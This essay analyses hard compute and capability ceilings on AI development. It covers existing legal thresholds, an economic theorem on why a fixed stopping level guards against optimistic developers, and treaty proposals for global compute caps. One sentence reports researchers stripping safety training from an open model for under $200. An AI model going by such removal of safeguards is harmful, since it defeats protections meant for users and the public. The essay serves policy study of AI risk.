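# Hard limits on AI development: when a fixed stopping level protects against optimistic developers

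## What a development ceiling is

A development ceiling is a binding rule that an AI project must stop at a level set in advance. For example, a regulator might limit the computing power that any training run may use, and a company might want to train a stronger model that would exceed the limit. The company shows the regulator that its present model behaved well in every trial, and its engineers see no sign that a model trained with ten times the computing power would behave worse. The ceiling forbids the run regardless of these results. Whether such a rule is wise depends largely on how far the company's confidence is justified and whether anyone else could tell.

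Computing power here means the amount of arithmetic used in training, the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs a thousand trillion of these a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

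Capability means what the finished model can do, and it is harder to measure than compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists three indicators of it, in rising order of cost and accuracy: training compute, scores on standard tests, and evaluations that test directly for dangerous skills such as help with biological weapons. A regulator can know compute before training begins, but it is a rough proxy for capability and becomes rougher as engineers learn to get more capability from the same compute. A ceiling can be set on either compute or capability. The stopping level is the point at which a ceiling halts a project or a developer halts of its own accord.

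### Triggers, pauses and speed limits

A development ceiling L requires that l, the highest level the company has reached by a given date, never exceed L. Say the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP and the company's last model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The next model would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so building it would break the ceiling.

A trigger threshold puts no bound on l. Passing it starts duties, such as reporting or testing. With a trigger at 10^27 FLOP, a company that performs those duties may start a run above that level. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes both a trigger and a ceiling. Above a lower "danger threshold", developers would have to satisfy a regulator with positive evidence of safety. Above a higher line, which Miotti would draw at 10^24 FLOP, no company could proceed, whatever its evidence, and only a single international institution could do the work.

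A pause of fixed length holds l constant between two dates, so a six-month pause makes the same run start six months later. A speed limit caps how much l may rise in a given period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) defines it as a cap on how far a developer can scale up a technology per unit of time, and in the paper's version the regulator revises the cap as information comes in. If the rule were that training compute may at most double each year, the company would reach 3 × 10^27 in the fourth year and could then go further. So a pause, a speed limit and a ceiling may all forbid the same run on a particular day. But a pause ends on a set date and a simple speed limit like the doubling rule allows more compute each year, whereas a ceiling stays the same until somebody changes the law.

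Another kind of ceiling is an adjustable limit, which a regulator raises or lowers as its own evidence changes. The company's test results change the limit only if the regulator finds them convincing.

### The numbers already in law

The two best-known compute figures in AI law are both triggers. The European Union's AI Act sets its figure at 10^25 FLOP, which was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the figure in that class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

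The developer must then notify the Commission, assess the systemic risks and mitigate them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission explained in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that it can request information, seek access to a model for evaluation, require mitigation and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act does not set a level of computing power at which training must stop. The closest it comes is Article 93, which lets the Commission request, case by case, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market.

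California's figure is ten times higher. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and a state department reviews the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The California State Assembly's committee analysis notes that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage such risks, but need not meet any particular standard. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,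 found in November that no state law yet set a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that the New York and Illinois laws also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The US federal government has done less to limit development but, in one episode, more to limit access. A 2023 executive order included a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 order invites laboratories to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily, and expressly rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing. The government did use export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, as Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.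 That was a hard prohibition, but it governed who could use existing models. Toh and Jain rightly separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may have it.

Development ceilings have now appeared in proposed laws. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), it would limit the computing power used for AI research, make developers wait before using new models for that research, and allow for speed limits and even absolute limits on capability, with the government deciding where to move the limits. This is mostly an adjustable limit combined with a speed limit. A companion bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Neither bill is law, and a federal discussion draft could interfere with both. The draft, which nobody has formally introduced, would override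 state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Why they disagree on the same evidence

The company and the regulator might disagree about the next model even if they looked at the same test results. Suppose both think it has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe model brings society 10 units of benefit and an unsafe one does 300 units of harm (the figures are invented, and only their proportions matter). The expected value to society is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 300, or −21, so a regulator who cares about society refuses to allow the model.

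Suppose now that the company bears only a tenth of the harm, because most of it would fall on people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Its expected payoff is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6, so it wants to proceed. In general, a party with a gain of B and a loss of H should proceed when its confidence exceeds H / (B + H), which is about 97% for the regulator and 75% for the company. If both have the same confidence and it lies between those figures, they will disagree about whether to proceed even though neither has misread the evidence.

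Such a gap can also open when winners gain out of proportion to everyone else, a case Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider in *Robust Technology Regulation*. If the company bore the full loss of 300 but gained 40 from success, perhaps because some of the 40 would be business taken from rivals, its sum would again come to +6.

Competition is the one source of disagreement that a ceiling could remove rather than merely overrule, though only if the ceiling also binds rivals. A company that expects a rival to take the same step next month may think that holding back would give up the prize without preventing the harm. On that reasoning, it should proceed at almost any level of confidence, even though it may wish that everyone would stop.

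The developer and the regulator may also differ simply in their attitude to risk. An investor with stakes in fifty companies can absorb the loss of one, and may accept a gamble that a cautious public would turn down at the same odds and stakes. In the later version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo cover all these cases with a single assumption, that the developer is less averse to risk than the regulator, meaning that it gives more weight than society does to each further gain and less to each further loss. So if the two share the same beliefs and have nothing more to learn, the developer's preferred stopping level is at least as high as the regulator's. The assumption depends on the regulator having the preferences of society at large, so it would not fit a government that wants its own country to win the race.

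### What the developer learns first, and what nobody can unlearn

So far both sides have held the same belief, but in practice the company designs the tests, runs them and reads the results first. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish several forms of this advantage, including seeing evidence that the regulator never sees and seeing the same evidence sooner. California law allows a small lag of the second kind by giving companies 15 days to report an incident. Staffing matters as well. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin.

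The regulator cannot solve this problem by asking the company what it knows. In the example above, a company that is 90% confident knows that the regulator would stop it at 90% and let it through at 97%, so it has a reason to report 97%. The regulator knows this too, and discounts the report. A company that really is 97% confident then loses out because it has no easy way to prove it, and society forgoes a step that both sides would have wanted. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that regulators often cannot know beforehand what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn the answer at all. Their formal model of a developer who learns in private starts from this deeper difficulty.

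Ignorance matters more when mistakes are hard to undo, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that they are: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." A company can delete a model's weights, but its engineers still know how they made it, and so may anyone who has read their papers or hired them away. If the company has published the weights, deleting its own copy doesn't remove the model either, because anyone who downloaded it can alter it and pass it on. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a large open model for under $200 of computing. A power to recall a model is therefore a poor substitute for a stopping level, because a recall can take a product off the market but can't erase the knowledge of how to make it.

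Wrongly stopping an AI project is easier to reverse than wrongly allowing one. A regulator that stops a harmless project can let it resume next year, with the loss of a year's benefits, whereas allowing a harmful project may cause irreversible damage. But delay can also limit what we learn. In their work on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, where scaling up a technology reveals what it does, from learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time alone. A ceiling still allows learning by waiting but prevents learning by doing beyond the stopping level. How worthwhile this is depends on which kind of learning would have revealed the danger, and whether it would have done so in time.

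There are four main positions on what to do about the company and its planned run. Defenders of a fixed ceiling would stop the run at a level set beforehand, because they do not trust anyone to tell justified confidence from unjustified confidence once the results are in. Defenders of an adjustable limit would also stop it, but would raise or lower the limit as the regulator itself learns more. Those who favour graduated duties, taxes and liability would let the run go ahead and hold the company responsible for it, with stricter obligations or higher costs as the risk grows. Opponents of any ceiling expect a compulsory stop to do more harm than it could prevent, because benefits would be lost and rivals would gain ground.

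## The case for a fixed stopping level

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo make a mathematical case for a fixed ceiling. They ask what rule a regulator should adopt if it has no idea what a developer will learn in private, and they rank each rule by its worst-case result. The best rule by this measure leaves development unrestricted and untaxed up to a set level and forbids it beyond that.

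The paper dates from August 2024, and Koh and Sanguanmoo revised it in November 2025. In the 2024 version, the developer also paid a tax on entry because the regulator valued revenue, but the revision dropped that tax. In the general model, the limit moves as the regulator learns. It stays fixed if only the developer learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat that case as an approximation of the short run, when firms learn faster than officials can respond.

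### The model

A technology is either safe or harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. The developer raises its level l from zero and may stop at any point, but can never lower it. The level may stand for training compute, capability, or how widely people use the product. Every rise in l benefits society if the technology is safe and hurts society if it is harmful.

The developer and the regulator begin with the same belief, say a 90% chance that the technology is safe. The developer then learns as it builds. It can learn any amount at any pace, as long as it reasons correctly from what it sees. The average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore equal its present belief. For example, a developer at 90% might have a 0.8 probability of becoming certain that the technology is safe and a 0.2 probability of falling to 50%, which averages to 90%. If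 it expected good news on balance, it should already be more confident. The regulator observes only the level the developer has reached.

As in the earlier examples, the developer is less cautious than the regulator. Formally, its payoff is an increasing convex function (one whose curve bends upwards) of society's payoff. Moving to a higher level is a gamble that improves the outcome if the technology is safe and worsens it if not. The proof uses one consequence of this convexity, which is that a regulator with the same belief would turn down any such gamble that the developer turns down.

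The regulator chooses a schedule of charges, one for each level at which the developer might stop. A charge can be zero, a tax, a subsidy, or a sum so large that it amounts to a prohibition. A schedule can therefore represent complete freedom, ordinary taxes, ceilings and any mixture of these, but not liability, where the payment depends on how the technology turns out. For each schedule, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the private learning and developer preferences that would leave society worst off. Society's expected payoff in that case is the schedule's worst-case guarantee, and the best schedule is the one with the highest guarantee.

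### Why free development up to a ceiling gives the best guarantee

Let V(b, l) be society's expected payoff at level l when the chance of safety is b, and let m be the level the regulator would pick if it had to decide today, when that chance is 90%. V(0.9, m) is then the highest expected payoff possible at 90%. By the paper's first theorem, a ceiling at m with no charge below it guarantees V(0.9, m), and no schedule guarantees more.

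The second claim holds because, under any schedule, the developer might learn nothing. It would then stop at a level it could have named on the first day, and society's expected payoff would be what that level yields at 90%. By definition, no level yields more at 90% than m does, so no schedule can guarantee more than V(0.9, m).

It remains to show that the ceiling at m never delivers less. There are two ways in which development can end under it:

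1. The developer stops early, at some level l below m, with a private belief b. It could have gone on to m without paying anything and chose not to, so at belief b it likes l at least as much as m. The more cautious regulator, if it held belief b, would agree. Hence V(b, l) is at least V(b, m).
2. The developer reaches m and has to stop there, again with some private belief b. Society's expected payoff is then exactly V(b, m), whether the developer is elated or merely hopeful.

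Either way, society does at least as well as V(b, m), where b is the developer's final belief. V(b, m) is the safe payoff weighted by b plus the harmful payoff weighted by 1 − b. Averaged over all the beliefs the developer might end up with, b is 90%, so the average of V(b, m) is V(0.9, m), which completes the proof.

The worst case under this ceiling is that the developer learns nothing. Private learning can only help, because it matters only when it leads the developer to stop early, which the regulator would also have wanted. This argument requires development below the ceiling to cost no money. Otherwise the developer might stop to save money, and the regulator could no longer assume that the developer had seen something worrying.

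The proof's only assumption about the developer's preferences is that the developer is less cautious than society, so the regulator doesn't need to know anything else about them. But without knowing more, the regulator can't replace the ceiling with a steep tax. For any finite charge on going past m, there could be a developer who values success enough to pay it and continue without having learned anything new. Koh and Sanguanmoo use such a developer to show that every schedule with the best guarantee must forbid levels above m. If the regulator could put an upper bound on how much the developer values success, a large enough finite penalty would have the same effect as a ban.

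The developer in this model is optimistic but unbiased. The proof also covers an overconfident developer, one that always overstates the chance of safety. If such a developer stops early, the lower level looks better even on its inflated estimate of safety, and would look better still on an accurate one. Overconfidence makes early stops rarer, so society gets less of the bonus, but the guarantee doesn't fall. Unwarranted pessimism would lower the guarantee, because a developer who underestimates the safety of its own technology might abandon something safe.

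### Bad-news learning and weak optimism

A guarantee against the worst case is worth little if the worst case is far-fetched. Koh and Sanguanmoo answer this objection by working out the worst case when there is no ceiling, and it has a familiar form.

Suppose that a harmful technology reveals itself only through a sudden, conclusive warning, such as a serious accident, and that a safe one never gives such a warning. Let S(l) be the chance that a harmful technology has given no warning by level l. If all has been quiet so far, Bayes' rule puts the developer's confidence at

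b(l) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × S(l)).

If half of all harmful technologies would have given a warning by now and this one has not, the developer's confidence that it is safe rises from 90% to about 95%. If nine in ten would have done so, confidence rises to about 99%. In this process, called bad-news learning, each period without a warning justifiably makes the developer more confident, whereas in breakthrough learning each period without a success lowers confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect bad-news learning wherever harm is rare and extreme. Their examples are engineered pandemics, financial crashes set off by new instruments, and catastrophes from misaligned AI.

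A developer's growing confidence may or may not justify going further. Under weak optimism, the developer is confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same belief would stop. Under strong optimism, both would continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a ceiling, and under any schedule that leaves the developer less cautious than the regulator, the worst learning process is bad-news learning that produces weak optimism at every step. In that process, warnings arrive just often enough that a developer who has received none is indifferent between stopping and continuing.

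A developer who learns nothing stops at the level it considers best given its initial belief. It goes further only if the absence of warnings reassures it, which requires that harmful technologies sometimes give warning. The process that hurts society most must therefore reveal some dangers, but it reveals as few as possible, as late as possible, when much of the damage has already happened. Under this process, the developer builds a safe technology to the full and usually discovers that a harmful one is harmful, but too late to prevent much of the damage.

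Learning can thus leave society worse off than ignorance. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to challenge a common defence of rapid development. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argues that releasing systems gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make them safe. Altman may still be right, since experience may bring clear and early warnings. But a promise to learn is not a safeguard in itself, because the outcome depends on when the bad news comes.

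Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that scientists at the frontier publish serious concerns about misalignment and loss of control, yet keep building. They are right that this is consistent with weak optimism, but it is equally consistent with strong optimism, or with the fear that a rival will get there first, so it adds little to the case that weak optimism describes AI developers today.

### A worked example

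An example in the 2024 version of the paper makes the danger easy to compute. Koh and Sanguanmoo let W be the monetary value of the technology, which equals l if it is safe and −l if it is harmful. Each party's payoff is −exp(−cW), where c measures its aversion to risk. To use invented numbers, suppose c is 0.5 for the developer and 1.5 for the regulator, and both start 90% sure the technology is safe.

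It is simpler to drop the minus sign and speak of losses. With belief b, the expected loss at level l is

b × e^(−cl) + (1 − b) × e^(cl).

With no development the loss is 1. As l rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at l = ln(odds) / 2c, where the odds are b / (1 − b). When b is 90%, the odds are 9 and their logarithm is 2.20, so the developer prefers to stop at 2.20 and the regulator at 0.73. At 0.73 the regulator's two terms are 0.3 each, so its expected loss is 0.6. A ceiling at that level guarantees a loss of at most 0.6, whatever the developer learns.

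Without a ceiling, a developer who learns nothing stops at a level of 2.20. The regulator's expected loss is then 2.7, already much worse than if nobody had built the technology.

Now suppose the developer learns in the worst way. Under the formula for the preferred level, it needs odds of e^l before it wants to be at level l, so beyond level 2.20 warnings must be frequent enough that their absence raises the odds along that curve. At level 5 with no bad news, the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the developer is 99.3% sure that the technology is safe, but a regulator with the same belief would have stopped at level 1.67.

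For the odds to be e^l, the chance that the technology is harmful and has so far given no warning must be 0.9 × e^(−l). At level 5 this is about 0.6%, down from 10% at the start, so the developer has caught 94% of the harmful cases. But the regulator's loss in a harmful case is e^(1.5l), which at level 5 is about 1,800. The product of the chance and the loss is 0.9 × e^(0.5l), which rises with l because the loss grows faster than the chance falls. Cases in which the warning comes between levels 2.20 and 5 add 16.5 to the expected loss, and cases in which it has not come by level 5 add another 11. The total is about 27, ten times the loss from a developer who learns nothing. If development can reach level 10, the total is 395.

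| What the developer learns | Ceiling at 0.73 | No ceiling, development can reach 5 | No ceiling, development can reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| The truth, before it starts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bad news, timed in the worst way | 0.6 | 27 | 395 |

*The regulator's expected loss. With no development it is 1.*

These totals depend heavily on the gap between the regulator's c and the developer's. The undetected danger shrinks as e^(−l) because the developer's c is 0.5. If the regulator's c is 0.8, its loss in a harmful case grows only as e^(0.8l), so the product of the two falls as l rises. The expected loss under the worst learning is then 1.6 if development can reach level 5 and 2.4 if it can reach 10, and it stays below about 2.9 however far development can go. That is still worse than no development. If the regulator's c were more than twice the developer's,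 the product would rise with l and the expected loss would have no such ceiling.

The 2025 version has a similar example, in which the technology makes consumption grow or shrink exponentially. The regulator's coefficient of risk aversion is 2. If the developer's is 1.6, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3, but if it is 1.4, the payoff falls without limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo take this as a reason for caution, since a slight difference in attitude to risk can have enormous consequences. It is equally a reason not to rely on the size of the numbers, because nobody can measure the risk aversion of an AI company or a society to within 0.2.

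### Why a rule cannot separate the two kinds of optimism

Stopping every developer at 0.73 holds back some that have good reason to go on, but the regulator can't tell which ones they are. In the example, a developer at that level wants to continue if it is more than about 68% confident, whereas the regulator would want it to continue only above 90%. Suppose two developers reach that level. One has fallen to 80% after some troubling results, which makes it weakly optimistic, and the other is at 99% after excellent results, which makes it strongly optimistic. The regulator would like to stop the first and let the second continue, but it can see only that both are at 0.73 and want to go on.

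Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, since both would claim 99%. Charging a fee for passage doesn't help either, unless the regulator knows what each developer stands to gain. A fee that would deter a moderately ambitious developer at 80% would not deter a more ambitious one with the same belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that neither asking for reports nor randomizing the rule can raise the guarantee, because in the worst case under the ceiling the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't.

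A belief also stops counting as strong optimism above a certain level. At 99%, the regulator would go to 1.53 and the developer to 4.60, so the same belief is strong optimism at level 1 and weak optimism at level 2. Even if the regulator could verify the 99%, lifting the ceiling altogether would replace one mistake with a larger one, because the developer would then go to 4.60.

The ceiling raises society's expected loss when it stops a developer whose high confidence in safety is justified. For a technology that really is 99% likely to be safe, the regulator's expected loss is 0.36 at the ceiling but would be 0.20 at a level of 1.53.

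### Is it right to plan for the worst?

Koh and Sanguanmoo write that they don't think worst-case planning is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it here because the worst case is both natural and very bad. An obvious objection is that bad-news learning may be natural, but warnings timed to keep the developer exactly on the edge are not.

Suppose that a harmful technology in the example produces warnings at a steady rate, with a 63% chance of one in each further level, rather than at the times that would do the most harm. A developer who sees no warning continues to the final level. The regulator's expected loss without a ceiling is 3.5 if development can reach level 5 and 44 if it can reach level 10, against 0.53 with the ceiling. The losses without a ceiling are roughly an eighth of the worst-case figures but still far above the loss from no development. If the chance of a warning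 in each level is 86%, the loss is only about 0.4 without a ceiling and 0.49 with it, so the ceiling does slight net harm. The danger therefore depends on warnings coming slowly relative to the growth of the damage, not on the worst possible timing. Whether warnings about AI come that slowly is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

Instead of planning for the worst case, a regulator could average over everything the developer might learn or want. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if this regulator's beliefs are spread over a wide enough range of possibilities, the best rule still includes a hard limit once the technology can go far enough. This is because some of those possibilities carry unbounded losses, and any chance of them, however small, eventually outweighs the rest. The argument therefore extends to people who reject worst-case reasoning, but only if they accept that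 the losses are unbounded.

The worked example builds in that premise. If the technology is safe, the regulator's loss can only fall from 1 to 0, so society can gain at most 1. If it is harmful, the loss at level 10 is more than three million. With payoffs like these, the gains lost to a ceiling are almost bound to look small next to the harm it could prevent. Suppose the regulator thinks that development can reach level 10 and that the developer will either learn the truth before starting or learn in the worst way. The regulator should then drop the ceiling only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the developer will learn the truth before starting.

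Now suppose that benefits and harms grow in step. At each level of development, the company from the earlier example brings society 10 units of benefit if its model is safe and 300 of harm if it isn't, but bears only 30 of the harm itself. If the model is 90% likely to be safe, the regulator would lose 21 units per level on average, so it sets the ceiling at zero. If development could otherwise reach level 5, society would expect to lose 105 units from a company that learns nothing, which is the worst case here, and to gain 45 from one that learns the truth before it starts. Under the ceiling, society gets nothing in either case. The regulator would therefore do better, on average, without the ceiling if it thought the company was more than 70% likely to learn the truth in time. If development could reach level 10, the expected loss and gain would both double, but the 70% threshold would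 stay the same.

The guarantee holds in both examples, since the proof requires only that benefits rise and harms deepen with the level. But the examples differ in how much a regulator should be willing to give up for it. The first fits someone who expects advanced AI to bring moderate gains if it goes well and ruin if it goes badly. If someone instead expects the gains to keep growing in proportion to the possible harm, the second example applies, and the ceiling carries a real risk for them.

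### Who sets the level, and for how many developers

The theorem sets the ceiling at the level that a society with the regulator's belief would choose. It takes that belief as given, but people's beliefs differ sharply. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the extreme risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. In the worked example, lowering the chance of harm from 10% to 0.1% would raise the right ceiling from 0.73 to 2.30, above the level where the original developer would have stopped on its own.

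Setting the ceiling too high does more harm than setting it too low. In the example, a ceiling at the right level guarantees a loss of at most 0.6. At half that level the guaranteed maximum rises to 0.69, and at twice that level it rises to 1, which is no better than a complete ban. A regulator unsure of the right level should therefore choose a lower one, provided that harms accelerate as they do in this example. The same calculation applies to a regulator whose attitude to risk differs from the public's. An overcautious official would do this society less harm than one who is too close to the industry.

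The model also has only one developer. In an appendix, Koh and Sanguanmoo extend it to several firms in a race. All the firms would suffer from the same disaster, but each would keep the gains from its own work. No firm gains by stopping before the others, so in equilibrium they all stop together, at the level the firm with the most to gain would choose if it were alone. The regulator can then treat the race as a single, very eager developer, and the theorem applies.

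This works because the firms in the appendix see everything that the others learn. Real competitors have reasons to keep their findings private. If one firm discovers a danger and stops, its rivals may carry on without knowing why it stopped. Private learning below the ceiling therefore no longer protects society as it does in the proof, because one firm's early stop doesn't halt development of the technology. The ceiling would still prevent every firm from going past it, if it binds all of them.

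### Evidence from practice

Koh and Sanguanmoo find support for their rule in regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under lighter rules but within limits, such as a cap on the number of customers. Britain's financial regulator proposed the first in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some version for financial technology. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

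Despite the popularity of sandboxes, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviewed ten years of experience and found little empirical evidence on whether they are good policy. Existing studies suggest that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part, but don't show whether anyone else gains from the resulting products. There is even less evidence on AI sandboxes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), only one of the 27 EU member states had a working sandbox when a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the EU deadline by a year to August 2027. Experience with capping the number of customers of a payments app also tells us little about capping how capable an AI system may become. The case for a fixed ceiling therefore rests on the theorem and its assumptions, with hardly any practical evidence to support it.

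In their 2026 paper on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where a limit on AI should lie, and who should decide it, to democratic deliberation. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught us a great deal. By their own account, a period without significant harm should raise everyone's confidence, but it would do so whether the technology was safe or a warning was still to come. A regulator would still have to ask whether confidence has risen enough to justify moving to the next level.

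## The case for capping computing power

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem describes the shape of a good limit but gives no figure for AI. Several proposals name a figure, or a capability, at which development must stop, but they mostly rest on other premises. A government may want a ceiling because it thinks developers are too optimistic, because rivals are pushing each other on, or because the next step looks too dangerous on evidence that everyone already has. Only the first reason depends on the argument about hidden knowledge. If the problem is rivalry, the government has to bind all the rivals at once. If the public evidence is alarming enough, it can refuse the next step without asking what developers know in private.

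### What the proposals would forbid

In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil drew up the two-threshold scheme for the AI Safety Summit in Britain. It would let only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) work above the upper threshold. MAGIC would be a high-security laboratory with scientists from every signatory country. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

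Anthony Aguirre set out two caps in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. One limits the total computation behind anything a model produces, and the other limits a running system's computation per second to about that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban defined by capability, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

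| Proposal | Limit | What it forbids | Exemptions | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Training above the limit | MAGIC | MAGIC can revise the limit, and can build stronger systems once it and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second | Producing any output that takes more | None proposed | Governments can adjust both figures. Any later decision to build AGI should follow scientific understanding and a global debate |
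| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | Training above the limits | Approved activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology | Years of success in making AI safe, expert consensus on the methods, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, or any one of six "precursor" traits | Developing or deploying such a system | None for superintelligence: the ban covers every person and entity | The ban is permanent. A separate pause on advanced AI ends when a new regulator has rules in place |

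The treaty draft also regulates smaller runs. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, and people could go on using existing models. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits at once if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could block a lasting increase or decrease. The limits would therefore be harder to change than Scher and colleagues suggest when they call them open to revision.

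The exemptions help show which problem each author has in mind. Miotti would let MAGIC train above 10^24 FLOP because it would have no competitors to outrun and would answer to governments. If training at that scale were too dangerous for anyone, MAGIC could not be exempt, so the scheme rests largely on concerns about rivalry and companies' judgement.

Miotti's distrust of companies resembles the argument that a fixed limit protects against optimistic developers. Miotti objects that voluntary safety policies let each company decide which risks are worth taking, require auditors to prove danger, and allow a company to drop its promises if it thinks a competitor is more reckless. The scheme therefore requires evidence of safety between the two thresholds. But Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to provide that evidence, so at first the requirement would work much like a ban.

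Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument counts against MAGIC's exemption. MAGIC would learn in private, as a company does, and a long quiet period could likewise make it more confident. It would also set its own limit. World leaders would have a say in how far it went, but they would rely on its researchers for evidence. This problem is separate from the power that the scheme would concentrate in a single institution.

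Scher and colleagues exempt activities rather than institutions, and their case rests mainly on the danger. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In the first worked example, the regulator had to be about 97% confident before allowing the next model. With those stakes, it could refuse based on Amodei's public estimate alone. Scher and colleagues use rivalry to explain why developers who hold such views carry on.

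Aguirre also starts from the danger, but wants the limits to be hard for a practical reason. Governments that distrust each other need a rule they can check, and they can count operations more easily than they can agree on whether a system is safe. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty draft's because it is meant to stop only a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption. Strict liability and licensing would cover systems below the cap.

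### Why so low a number?

The limit in the treaty draft is a tenth of the European trigger. A training run at that limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Several well-known models had exceeded the limit by 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI team would prefer to limit capability directly, but settled for limiting computing power because a developer can measure capability only after training, when a dangerous system would already exist. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. These laws can't be used to predict what a model with a given error could do in the world, and they hold only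 while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

A developer can have good reason to grow more confident that no dangerous level of computing power lies ahead, even as the risk of its next step rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that no dangerous level exists within the next five tenfold increases in computing power, and a 10% chance for each of the five that it is the one that reaches a dangerous level. After four safe steps, the developer's belief that all five are safe has risen from 50% to 83%. But the risk of the fifth step has also risen, from 10% to 17%, because all the remaining danger now lies there. The developer's growing confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it should go on, even though it has made no mistake and hidden nothing.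 This result depends on how the danger is spread. If most of it lay in the first step or two, each safe step would make the next one safer.

A driver loses little by braking in fog, whereas MIRI accepts that too low a threshold would forgo "a huge amount of value." It is also odd to set the limit at 10^24 FLOP when the frontier models of the time had already used far more and the MIRI team believed they were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. So why not set the limit at the frontier?

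The draft treaty sets its limit below the frontier partly because a treaty takes time. The team imagined it coming into force after one or two years, and assumed that the computing power needed for a given capability falls at least threefold each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the older methods. The rest of the gap is a margin for error, which the team wanted because companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons, and because AI was starting to speed up AI research. The draft would also ban research into better training methods, since a fixed limit would otherwise permit stronger models every year.

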